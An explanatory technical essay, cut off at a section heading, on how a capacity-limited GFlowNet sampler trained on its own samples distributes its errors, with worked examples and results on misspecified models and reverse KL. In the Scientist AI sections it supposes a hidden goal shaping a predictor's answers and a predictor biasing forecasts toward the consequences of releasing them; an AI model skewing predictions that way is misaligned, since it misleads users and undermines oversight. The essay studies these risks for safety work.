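# How self-chosen training samples decide where a capacity-limited sampler makes its errors

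## The question and the ideas it rests on

An amortized sampler is a neural network trained to draw random samples from a fixed probability distribution, called the target distribution. Such samplers are useful when we can compute how probable one outcome is relative to another but cannot list all the outcomes and add up their weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older method, runs a new search for every problem, changing a candidate outcome a little at a time and checking each change against the target. An amortized sampler does most of that work during training. It can then produce samples quickly, but its probabilities are only approximately right.

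In many training methods, the network generates the outcomes it trains on. A loss function measures how far off the network's probabilities for these outcomes are, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters. A network with enough parameters can in principle learn the correct probability of every outcome this way. A smaller one cannot, so some error always remains, and the choice of training outcomes affects which outcomes have that error. The question is whether this can systematically bias the network towards certain outcomes, even though the target distribution fixes the correct probability of each one.

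### A small case

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper proposing a safer kind of AI system, uses wet grass to explain why exact inference is hard. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it rained, but much harder to estimate how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, because one has to consider every other possible cause. The second estimate is of a posterior, the probability of an explanation given the evidence. A posterior is proportional to the explanation's prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true.

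Suppose there are only two causes, rain and a sprinkler, and their four combinations have the (invented) weights 2, 4, 3 and 1. A network with just two adjustable probabilities, one for rain and one for the sprinkler, cannot match the posterior if the second cannot depend on the first. In the posterior, the sprinkler ran on a third of the rainy days and three quarters of the dry ones, but the network must use the same probability for both. The last two columns of the table give two of the many possible compromises.

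| Explanation | Weight | Correct probability | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Rain only | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Sprinkler only | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Network A keeps the last three explanations in their correct ratio of 4 to 3 to 1 and puts all its error on "rain and sprinkler". Network B puts all its error on "neither" and keeps the first three in their correct ratio. A user would see rain in 80% of A's samples and 40% of B's, when the correct figure is 60%. If such a network trains on its own samples, those samples help determine which kind of compromise it settles into.

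This question matters most to the proponents of Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. They argue that if training aims at a single well-defined posterior, each query has exactly one possible answer at the optimum, so a hidden goal cannot change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes this argument but concedes that a real trained network will not reach the global optimum. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the work, also told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that neural networks will always make some mistakes. A network that never reaches the posterior leaves some room for a hidden goal to affect its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore base their formal safety case partly on how rare dangerous patterns of error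 should be among imperfect networks.

### Building a sample step by step

Much of the theory concerns generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which are samplers that build an object through a series of small decisions. They are trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a given positive number, called its reward. In the wet-grass example, the object is an explanation and the reward is its weight.

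Each partly built object is a state. The process begins in an empty initial state, moves to "rain" or "no rain", and then reaches one of the four complete explanations. The path from start to finish is a trajectory. At each state the network assigns a probability to every possible next step, and these probabilities make up the forward policy $P_F$. Multiplying them along a trajectory $\tau$ gives $P_F(\tau)$, the chance that the sampler follows that path.

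Here only one path leads to each explanation, because the network always samples rain before sprinkler. If it could sample them in either order, two paths would lead to "rain and sprinkler", and the probability of producing that explanation would be the sum over both. For a molecule or a large graph, the number of paths can be exponential, which makes the sum infeasible to compute. GFlowNets avoid this sum with a backward policy, $P_B$, which works backward from the finished object and assigns probabilities to the possible previous states at each step. These probabilities divide the object's reward among its paths, for instance equally between two. Each path, or trajectory, then has its own correct value, called its pointwise target.

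The sum of all the rewards, 10 in the wet-grass case, is called the partition function. Dividing a reward by this sum gives its probability. In realistic problems the sum is unknown, so the network learns an estimate $Z_\theta$ along with everything else, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, combined these pieces into a loss that training can compute from one trajectory at a time. For a trajectory $\tau$ that ends in the object $x$ with reward $R(x)$, it is

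$$\mathcal{L}_{TB}(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z_\theta\,P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right)^2 .$$

The numerator is the probability "flow" that the network currently sends along the trajectory, and the denominator is the flow it should send. Because the loss squares the logarithm of their ratio, sending twice the correct flow gives the same loss as sending half of it.

The trajectory from the start to "rain" and then to "rain only" has a reward of 4, and $P_B$ equals 1 because there is only one way to get there. Suppose that partway through training the network estimates the partition function at 8, gives rain a probability of 1/2, and gives "no sprinkler" a probability of 1/2 once it has chosen rain. The flow is 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2, half what it should be. The natural logarithm of 1/2 is about −0.69, so the loss is about 0.48. If further training brings the three numbers to 10, 3/5 and 2/3,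 the flow becomes 4 and the loss is zero.

### When the choice of samples makes no difference

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then $Z_\theta P_F(\tau)=R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)$ holds everywhere, and the sampler produces each object with exactly its correct probability. To show this, we sum both sides over all trajectories that end in the same object $x$. The backward probabilities of those trajectories sum to one, so $Z_\theta$ times the sampler's probability of producing $x$ equals $R(x)$. We then sum over all objects. The sampler's probabilities also sum to one, so $Z_\theta$ equals the total reward, and the probability of producing $x$ is $R(x)$ divided by that total. Zero loss on a single trajectory means little, because a wrong estimate of the partition function can cancel a wrong probability.

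In practice, training minimizes the average loss over trajectories drawn from a training distribution. An average of squares is zero only if every term with positive weight is zero, whatever the size of the weights. So if the network can express the exact solution, all training distributions with full support (every trajectory has some chance of appearing) have the same best sampler. When several paths lead to the same object, different backward policies route the flow differently, but each fixed backward policy has only one correct forward policy.

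Later work attaches the same conditions. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, require a sufficiently expressive model, an optimizer that converges and a training distribution with full support. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) also makes the guarantee conditional on the sampling policy covering all valid trajectories. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, add a result about tabular models, which store a separate adjustable number for each quantity instead of computing them all with a shared network. On a finite problem, gradient-based training can detect any error that remains in such a model, whatever the sampling distribution.

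Full support only requires a sampler to give every trajectory a nonzero probability. The usual network output meets this condition because it gives every step at least a tiny probability, but a trajectory with a probability of one in a trillion will practically never appear in training.

### What changes when the network is too small

A network is capacity-limited if no setting of its parameters matches all the pointwise targets at once. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. The guarantee above then does not apply, because the network cannot reach zero loss everywhere.

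The wet-grass network treats rain and sprinkler as independent, so its flow for "rain and sprinkler" times its flow for "neither" always equals its flow for "rain only" times its flow for "sprinkler only". For the correct weights, these products are 2 and 12, so the network's flows must contain errors that close this sixfold gap. Network A (with $Z_\theta=20$) sends a flow of 12 to "rain and sprinkler" instead of the correct 2. Network B (with $Z_\theta=15$) sends 6 to "neither" instead of the correct 1. Each network is exact on the other three outcomes, so it has a loss of about 3.21 on one trajectory and zero on the others.

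Which of the two is better depends entirely on the weights in the average. If all four explanations count equally, they tie at 0.80. If "rain and sprinkler" makes up 10% of the training samples and "neither" 30%, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.96. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) describes choosing where trajectories come from as choosing "scalarization weights for the multi-objective problem". Each trajectory is a separate objective, and scalarization combines them into one number by weighting them. The weights matter only when the network is too small to satisfy every objective and has to trade some off against others.

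On-policy training takes the trajectories from the network's current forward policy. The visitation distribution, meaning the states that the sampler reaches when it runs, is then also the training distribution. Judged on its own samples, network A has an average loss of 1.93, because it draws its one bad explanation 60% of the time. Network B, judged the same way, has 1.28. Every update to the parameters also changes the weights for the next update, which is why Whitammer and colleagues call on-policy weighting nonstationary. (The result is less chaotic than it sounds: on-policy trajectory balance follows, on average, the gradient of a well-known measure of distance between distributions, the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence.)

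Off-policy training takes trajectories from sources other than the current policy, such as a stored collection of earlier samples or a run of the backward policy from known good objects. In the most common variant, used by Madan and colleagues, the sampler follows the current policy most of the time and picks a step uniformly at random the rest of the time. This counts as off-policy, but the network's current behaviour still determines most of what it trains on. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, describe GFlowNet training in general as a bootstrapping process because the current policy supplies the new samples in every round.

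### Capacity limits and exploration failures

A sampler can also be wrong about an outcome because that outcome never came up in training. This exploration failure can look exactly like a capacity limit.

With a third adjustable probability, the wet-grass network can make the sprinkler behave differently on rainy and dry days, and so can match the posterior perfectly. But if "rain and sprinkler" never comes up in training, the network can reach zero loss on the other three explanations while giving the missing one any probability. It could even end up as an exact copy of network A, with indistinguishable samples. If both networks then train on "rain and sprinkler", the larger one corrects its error and stays right about everything else, whereas network A can only reduce its error there by moving some of it to other explanations.

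With self-sampling, exploration failures mostly involve outcomes that the network draws too rarely. A network that draws "rain and sprinkler" far too often soon trains on that combination and can correct the error. But if it wrongly gives the combination a probability of one in a million, it almost never draws it, and the error can persist.

Hu and colleagues give the distinction a mathematical form. Write $D$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the sampler's distribution over objects and the target, added up over both directions. Their bound has this form:

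$$D \le c\,(\epsilon\sqrt{C} + K g).$$

Capacity enters through $\epsilon$, the worst-case error, over all parameter settings, that small changes to the parameters could not remove. Exploration enters through the coverage ratio $C$, which is large if training seldom visits the trajectories where the sampler and the target disagree. The last term shrinks as $g$, the size of the loss gradient, approaches zero. The constant $K$ describes how well-behaved the network is, and $c$ is at most 2 for trajectory balance.

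In this bound, poor coverage multiplies the error from limited capacity. The training distribution also affects $\epsilon$, which is an average under that distribution. The small wet-grass network can fit any three of the four explanations, so it has an $\epsilon$ of zero when trained on only three. If the sampler is wrong about the fourth, the coverage ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

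In real systems, errors may also remain because training stopped too early. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) points out that the objectives pin down the correct distribution only at exact optima, while practical training uses networks of finite capacity. Shen and colleagues found that GFlowNets kept drawing low-reward objects too often, in some cases even after tens of thousands of training rounds. They also cite earlier work on small molecules where, after training, the logarithm of the sampling probability rose by only 0.58 for each unit rise in the logarithm of the reward; a perfect sampler would give 1. Replaying high-reward samples, changing the loss and representing the choices differently (in a form no more expressive than before) brought improvements of up to ten times, so some of the error was evidently not due to limited capacity. Any experiment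 on self-chosen samples therefore has to show that the network could not fit the target before the remaining error can be attributed to capacity.

### What "bias towards an outcome" can mean

People who worry about bias shaped by outcomes may mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Content-dependent bias is error that varies systematically with which outcome the network is predicting or sampling. Networks A and B both have it. This is expected because any model too simple for its data will be wrong in some places more than others, and the pattern will depend on which data it was trained on most.

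Bias can also reinforce itself through early visits. A sampler that finds one good region early may keep returning to it, train mostly on samples from there, and neglect the rest. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates something close to this with a target made of several rings. A GFlowNet that follows its own policy with occasional random steps may keep sampling a region it already approximates well and misrepresent other regions of high probability. A sign of reinforcement is that two runs with the same target and architecture but different early samples end with different errors. Content-dependent bias does not require a history of self-chosen samples, because a small network trained on one fixed set of samples will have it too.

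Consequence-dependent bias is error that depends on what releasing the answer would cause. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, illustrates this in its plain-language account *The Case for Scientist AI* with a footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the prediction come true. In the wet-grass example, a gardener might read the sampler's estimate and turn on the sprinkler whenever rain seems unlikely. A sampler with consequence-dependent bias would understate the chance of rain because the gardener would then turn on the sprinkler. If the gardener stopped reading the estimates, the bias would change, although the four weights would still be 2, 4, 3 and 1.

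Trajectory balance contains no term for the gardener. It compares the network's flow with a reward fixed in advance, and choosing different samples changes only how much each comparison counts. So a capacity-limited network that trains on its own samples can easily acquire content-dependent bias, perhaps even the self-reinforcing kind, without any signal about consequences. These errors could still correlate with consequences by accident. Network B understates rain, so its samples would keep the gardener's sprinkler running even though nothing in training aimed at that result. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, and they allow for such accidents by including a separate factor in their safety bound for how much training might still concentrate on dangerous predictors.

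## Theory: how a fixed training distribution picks among imperfect fits

Networks A and B made different compromises when the grass was wet, and the weights in the training average determined which one scored better. Statisticians worked out the general result long before anyone trained a neural sampler. They assumed the data came from a fixed source, which is a simpler case than a sampler that keeps changing its own training distribution.

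### The best approximation depends on the inputs

Suppose a model predicts an outcome $y$ from an input $x$, but no setting of its parameters $\theta$ gives the true probabilities. One can still fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The econometrician Halbert White studied this case in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982). As the data grow, the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, although that limit may be wrong about the quantities one cares about. Shalizi, a statistician who reviewed White's book on the subject, explains that the goal becomes finding the best approximation to the truth.

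"Best" here means closest in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's. If $\mu(x)$ is the share of the data that has input $x$, the limit is

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \sum_x \mu(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The input distribution $\mu$ appears only as a set of weights. It does not affect the true probabilities $p(\cdot\mid x)$, but it can change which parameters fit best.

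Fitting a straight line to the curve $y=x^2$ shows this. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares line has a slope of 1. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the slope is 3, even though every data point still lies exactly on the same curve. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that two studies can find seemingly contradictory slopes just because their inputs cluster in different places. With many input variables, the cause is almost impossible to diagnose from the summary statistics that studies usually publish.

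If some parameters $\theta^*$ reproduce the true probabilities, they are optimal however the training distribution weights the inputs. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof. At every input, the KL divergence is zero for $\theta^*$ and at least zero for any other parameters, so no weighted average of these divergences can be lower for other parameters than for $\theta^*$. The same argument made the choice of samples harmless for a large enough GFlowNet. It also applies when outcomes are noisy and even the correct model makes prediction errors.

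*Models as Approximations II* (2016) turns the result into a definition, calling a fitted quantity well specified if it does not depend on the input distribution. For the slope of a least-squares line, this holds exactly when the true relationship is a straight line. The paper adds that in real data there are only degrees of misspecification. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns that ignoring the input distribution is "perilous under misspecification".

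Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed how to weight training data from one distribution when the predictions will be used on another. With a misspecified model and plenty of data, the best weight for each input is the ratio of its density in the population of interest to its density in the sample. Equal weights are best when the model is correct. For samples of moderate size, the best weights fall in between, and Shimodaira chose them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

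All this also applies to an amortized sampler, where the inputs are states, the true probabilities are the pointwise targets, and $\mu$ is the training distribution. Even if every target is exactly right, a capacity-limited network will give different answers under different $\mu$.

### Two skies and one number

Suppose a sampler sees today's sky and samples tomorrow's weather. The correct probability of rain is 0.9 after a grey sky and 0.5 after a hazy one, but its network is so small that it must use the same probability for both.

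Networks usually represent a probability $p$ by its logit, the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The target logit is $\ln 9\approx 2.197$ for grey skies and 0 for hazy ones. Let $w$ be the share of grey skies in training and $\ell$ the logit that the two skies share. If the loss is the squared error in logits, its average is

$$w(\ell-2.197)^2+(1-w)\,\ell^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ell=2.197\,w$. The best answer is therefore proportional to the share of grey skies in training.

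| Share of grey skies | Best shared logit | Probability of rain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.555 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.099 | 0.750 | 1.21 |
| 0.90 | 1.977 | 0.878 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 2.175 | 0.898 | 0.05 |

In every row the network predicts too little rain after a grey sky and too much after a hazy one. The two logit errors always add up to 2.197, and the weights determine how much of that total comes from each error.

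No weighting is neutral, including the equal weights that give 0.75. Suppose we split grey skies into light grey and dark grey, both with a 0.9 chance of rain, and give these two kinds and hazy skies equal weight. Grey skies then make up two thirds of the training data and the answer rises to 0.81, although the weather has not changed. The answer also depends on the loss. With the usual log-likelihood loss, equal weights on grey and hazy skies give 0.70 instead of 0.75.

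Some weightings suit a given purpose better than others. If nine in ten of the skies a user will ask about are grey, Shimodaira's rule gives $w=0.9$, which minimizes that user's average loss. But the same network will predict rain with a probability of 0.88 after a hazy sky, when the correct probability is 0.5, so it is badly biased for anyone who asks mostly about hazy skies.

A low loss on the training distribution is weak evidence that a sampler is accurate elsewhere. In the last column of the table, where 99% of skies are grey, the average loss is only 0.05, but the network is no more capable than before and its forecast for hazy skies is at its worst. *Models as Approximations I* describes the same effect in regression, where a straight line looks well specified if the inputs cover only a narrow range.

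### From training loss to sampling error

Hu and colleagues work out what a low loss does guarantee for a GFlowNet. They start from the log-flow imbalance $h(\tau)$ of a trajectory, which is the logarithm that trajectory balance squares. For network A it is $\ln 6\approx 1.79$ on "rain and sprinkler" and zero on the other three explanations. (The theorems also cover flow matching and detailed balance, two older GFlowNet losses that compare flows at single states or single steps.)

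As before, $D$ is the KL divergence between sampler and target, added up over both directions. Write $P_R(\tau)$ for the probability a trajectory should have. The logarithm of $P_F(\tau)/P_R(\tau)$ is $h(\tau)$ plus a constant that comes from the error in the estimated partition function. In the sum over both directions this constant cancels, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. That leaves

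$$D\le\sum_\tau \big(P_F(\tau)-P_R(\tau)\big)\,h(\tau),$$

with equality if only one path leads to each object. For network A only "rain and sprinkler" contributes. The network gives it a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, so $D=0.4\times1.79\approx0.72$.

In a realistic problem nobody can compute this sum over all trajectories, but training does estimate the average loss $L$ under the training distribution. Hu and colleagues connect the two with the inequality

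$$D\le c\sqrt{C L}.$$

Here $c$ is the sum of the absolute differences between $P_F$ and $P_R$, which is 0.8 for network A. The coverage ratio $C$ is the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's share of this sum to its share of the training samples. Half of network A's sum comes from "rain and sprinkler". If all four explanations are equally common in training, $C$ is 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the average loss is 0.80, so the bound is 1.01.

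If "rain and sprinkler" instead makes up only 10% of the training samples and the other three explanations 30% each, the average loss falls to 0.32, the coverage ratio rises to 5, and the bound is still 1.01. The bound should stay the same because the network is the same in both cases. The loss is lower only because training samples the bad explanation less often.

Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, had already related coverage to the number of samples that training needs. That number grows in proportion to the largest ratio, across all trajectories, of target probability to sampling probability. If a trajectory should appear once in a hundred draws but the sampler tries it once in a million, the largest ratio is at least 10,000. Hu and colleagues note that Yu analyses different losses from the squared log-ratio that people use in practice, so the two sets of results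 are not interchangeable.

### Errors that the gradient cannot detect

Training stops making progress when the gradient of the loss is close to zero. For a small network, this can happen while the imbalance is still large. Hu and colleagues split the imbalance into two parts to work out how large it is.

A small change to the parameters changes the imbalance on many trajectories at once, in a pattern that depends on the network. Of all the patterns the network can produce, one best cancels the current imbalance, leaving the smallest average squared remainder under the training distribution. The gradient depends only on the part that this pattern cancels. The remainder contributes nothing to the gradient, however large it is. The remainder's worst-case size over all parameter settings is called the network's "parameterization incompleteness" and is the $\epsilon$ in the paper's bound on sampling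 error.

The same split applies to the two skies. Changing the shared logit can only shift the errors for grey and hazy skies by the same amount. At the optimum no shift helps, and the remaining error is $-2.197(1-w)$ for grey skies and $+2.197w$ for hazy ones. Its root mean square under the training distribution is $2.197\sqrt{w(1-w)}$, which is 1.10 when the skies are equally common and 0.22 when 99% of them are grey.

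So the one-number network counts as almost complete if it trains almost entirely on grey skies. But the coverage ratio $C$ grows as hazy skies become rarer, so $\epsilon\sqrt{C}$ in the bound does not shrink to zero.

Tabular models leave no such remainder, even though a table with one entry per step can have far fewer entries than there are trajectories. The proof relies on a trajectory's imbalance being a sum of contributions from its steps. This makes it possible to work backward from the finished objects and compute the expected imbalance still to come from each state. At every state, what the next step adds beyond this expectation averages to zero, so adjusting that state's own probabilities can cancel it. The estimate of the partition function absorbs the single constant that remains. Under some regularity conditions, a tabular model that covers the relevant trajectories therefore samples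 correctly if its gradient vanishes.

The proof fails when two states share a parameter, because adjusting it for one state also changes the other. This happens with the two skies and with the sprinkler on rainy and dry days in networks A and B.

### How fast training reaches the floor

Hu and colleagues also ask how long training takes. With a fixed training distribution, and step sizes that shrink in proportion to one over the number of steps, they prove that after $T$ steps

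$$\mathbb{E}[L]=O\!\left(\bar\epsilon^{\,2}+\tfrac1T\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=O\!\left(\bar\epsilon+\tfrac1{\sqrt T}\right).$$

Here $\bar\epsilon$ bounds the undetectable remainder at every step. Taking a hundred times as many steps makes the shrinking part of the bound on $D$ ten times smaller but does not change $\bar\epsilon$.

These rates require a smooth loss and gradient noise with limited variance. They also require any error that the network could correct to produce a gradient of at least a certain strength, measured by a constant $\lambda$. The bound on $D$ also requires a coverage ratio that stays below some fixed limit throughout training.

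If the training distribution moves as well, an update that reduces the errors can also shift weight onto the errors that remain. The rates survive if

$$\rho=\frac{C_\omega K_\theta}{\sqrt\lambda}<1 .$$

The constant $C_\omega$ measures how much the average loss changes when the sampling distribution changes, and $K_\theta$ measures how far the sampling parameters move with each update. When $\rho$ is below one, each update is expected to reduce the loss by more than the change of weights can increase it. A sampler that trains on its own draws copies each update in full, so $K_\theta$ is 1 and the result depends on the other two constants.

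The appendix lists ways to lower $\rho$. Taking a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples from an unchanging exploration distribution multiplies the bound on $C_\omega$ by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. The effect is weak, since halving the bound requires taking three quarters of the samples from that distribution. Mixing in these samples also changes the coverage ratio and $\lambda$, so both have to be recalculated. Drawing samples from a separate copy of the policy that applies only half of each update halves $K_\theta$.

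If a separate rule also keeps updating the backward policy, each trajectory's pointwise target changes, but the target distribution over finished objects stays the same. Hu and colleagues show that these updates must shrink at least as fast as $T^{-3/2}$ to preserve the rates above.

Nobody yet knows how often real training meets these conditions. The paper notes that coverage, conditioning and drift all need checking in practice, especially with neural networks. The condition on $\rho$ is sufficient but not necessary, so training may well work when that condition doesn't hold.

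More important for the question of bias, the theorems limit the size of the error but not its direction. Suppose all we knew about network A was that $D$ is at most 1.01. The correct probability of rain is 60%, but the network's estimate could be anywhere from about 14% to 96%. The undetectable remainder is negative for grey skies and positive for hazy ones, but the proof squares it, which removes the sign. The bounds are also only upper limits, so a large bound does not show that any bias exists. To find the direction of any bias, we need to know which parameters the network shares between states and which states it mostly trains on.

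### When the weights stop mattering

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, which raises the question of whether weighting the examples has any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks assigned more images to the more heavily weighted class. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect.

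They also compared the networks image by image. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine runs, which removes some random disagreement. Even so, changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the random starting point.

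Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, offered a theory of this finding based on which solution gradient descent tends to reach when many would fit. But a sampler has to get the probability itself right, while a classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of a boundary. If a network's output probability moves from 0.6 to 0.99, the predicted label stays the same, but the distribution it samples from changes a great deal.

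The squared-error case in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) is a closer match to trajectory balance. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, means training on the unweighted average loss.) The model is linear, with more parameters than training examples. Every gradient step moves its parameters along some combination of the training inputs, however the examples are weighted. Only one parameter setting reachable by such steps fits all the data, so the model must end up there if its training error goes to zero. Models trained with different weightings then agree even on inputs they never trained on.

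This remains true if the weights keep changing during training. Zhai and colleagues prove that the error goes to zero if the weights settle to positive values and the steps are small enough. They extend the result to very wide neural networks, with a gap that shrinks as the width grows. In a demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, three weighting schemes, one of them adaptive, converged to the same parameters.

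A modern sampler may still be affected by its training distribution, because the theorem assumes a fixed, finite list of examples whose inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The two skies violate linear independence because the network treats them as the same input. A GFlowNet can also have far more possible trajectories than parameters, and new trajectories keep arriving as it trains.

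Regularization can restore part of the effect of importance weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, did this, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, also interacted with the weights, for reasons they could not determine. They found it odd that the strength of an unrelated penalty should determine how much the weights count. Zhai and colleagues offer an explanation. In their setting, a penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to keep the network from fitting its training data, which in effect makes a large network capacity-limited. If the training loss still falls below some small value $e$, the predictions differ from those of an unweighted, unpenalized network by at most the order of $\sqrt e$.

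Between a network that is far too small and one that can fit everything, weighting the examples still works, but less strongly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this range by retraining only the last layer of a classifier. In their model, when the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one parameter for every five examples, equalizing the two classes' error rates takes a weight of 7 on the rare class. The usual rule, which uses the ratio of the class sizes, gives only 4. As the number of parameters approaches two for every five examples, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can equalize the errors. On photographs of faces, the rare class also needed a larger weight when there were fewer examples per parameter.

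Stopping training early has a similar effect to limiting capacity. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights that compensated for the imbalance, it learned all of these distinctions more evenly, by about step 70. In a simplified model, they show that both losses eventually lead to the same solution and that the time to learn the common distinctions, relative to the rare ones, shrinks with the square root of the imbalance.

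At step 100, the unweighted network's errors are concentrated on the rare digits. Another hundred steps of training would show that a lack of capacity is not the cause, though someone who stopped at step 100 might think it was.

A model can fail to learn a small part of its training mixture even after long training. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% when they made up 40%. A smaller model, with 70 million parameters, still recalled almost nothing at a 20% share after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

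Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity minimizes its average loss by using each unit of capacity where it reduces that loss most. As long as each biography is rare enough, that is always on the web text, but once the share of biographies passes a threshold, they suddenly become worth storing. The theory assumes that the model has reached the best fit its capacity allows, which is hard to confirm in practice. The training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster as the share of biographies fell, so slow learning may account for some of the missing facts.

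In the two-skies example, the answer changed smoothly with the weights, but here a modest change in the mixture decided whether the model learned a whole category of facts, all correctly labelled. The remedy that follows from the theory is to drop some biographies at random and repeat the rest more often within the same share of the mixture, so that each remaining biography is common enough to be worth storing. Models trained this way memorized significantly more biographies than models trained on the full set.

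## Theory: why training on one's own samples amounts to minimizing reverse KL

In on-policy training, the training distribution changes with every update, so there are no fixed weights to put into the formulas for misspecified models. But the average update still reduces the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence from the sampler to its target. Whitammer and colleagues proved this in their work on variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a simpler family.

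### Deriving the identity

As before, $P_F(\tau)$ is the probability that the sampler follows trajectory $\tau$, $P_R(\tau)$ is the probability it should have, and $h(\tau)$ is the log-flow imbalance that trajectory balance squares. The reverse KL divergence averages a log-ratio over the sampler's own draws:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_F\|P_R)=\sum_\tau P_F(\tau)\log\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_R(\tau)} .$$

The policy's parameters appear twice here, in the weights and inside the logarithm, so the product rule gives two sums:

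$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\sum_\tau \nabla P_F(\tau)\,\log\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_R(\tau)}+\sum_\tau P_F(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_F(\tau).$$

The second sum is zero. Each of its terms equals $\nabla P_F(\tau)$, and since the probabilities always add up to one, their changes add up to zero. Substituting $P_F\nabla\log P_F$ for $\nabla P_F$ in the first sum turns it into an average over the sampler's draws:

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\!\left[\log\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_R(\tau)}\;\nabla\log P_F(\tau)\right].$$

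The last factor is the score function, the direction to move the parameters to make $\tau$ more likely. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so it makes trajectories less likely if the sampler draws them too often and more likely if it draws them too rarely.

We can't compute this log-ratio directly, but as before it differs from $h(\tau)$ only by a constant, here $\log(Z_\theta/Z)$, where $Z$ is the true partition function. A constant multiplied by the score function averages to zero over the sampler's draws, for the same reason that the second sum was zero. We can therefore replace the log-ratio with $h$, however wrong the estimate $Z_\theta$ is.

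If the backward policy is fixed and $Z_\theta$ has its own parameter, only $\log P_F$ in $h$ depends on the forward policy. The gradient of $h^2$ is then $2h\,\nabla\log P_F$, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\big[\nabla h(\tau)^2\big]=2\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(P_F\|P_R).$$

We can check this by hand on the small wet-grass network. Suppose the network gives both rain and the sprinkler a probability of 1/2 and estimates the partition function at 8, so it sends a flow of 2 to every explanation. The score function for the probability of rain is +2 for explanations with rain and −2 for those without.

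| Explanation | Correct flow | Imbalance $h$ | Score for rain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Rain only | 4 | −0.69 | +2 | −1.39 |
| Sprinkler only | 3 | −0.41 | −2 | +0.81 |
| Neither | 1 | +0.69 | −2 | −1.39 |

The products average −0.49, so the trajectory balance gradient averages −0.98. Differentiating the KL divergence directly gives $-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac83$, which is also −0.49. With an estimate of 10 instead of 8, every $h$ would rise by 0.22, but the averages would not change because the two scores of +2 would cancel the two of −2. Either way, training raises the probability of rain.

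### Why the samples must count as fixed data

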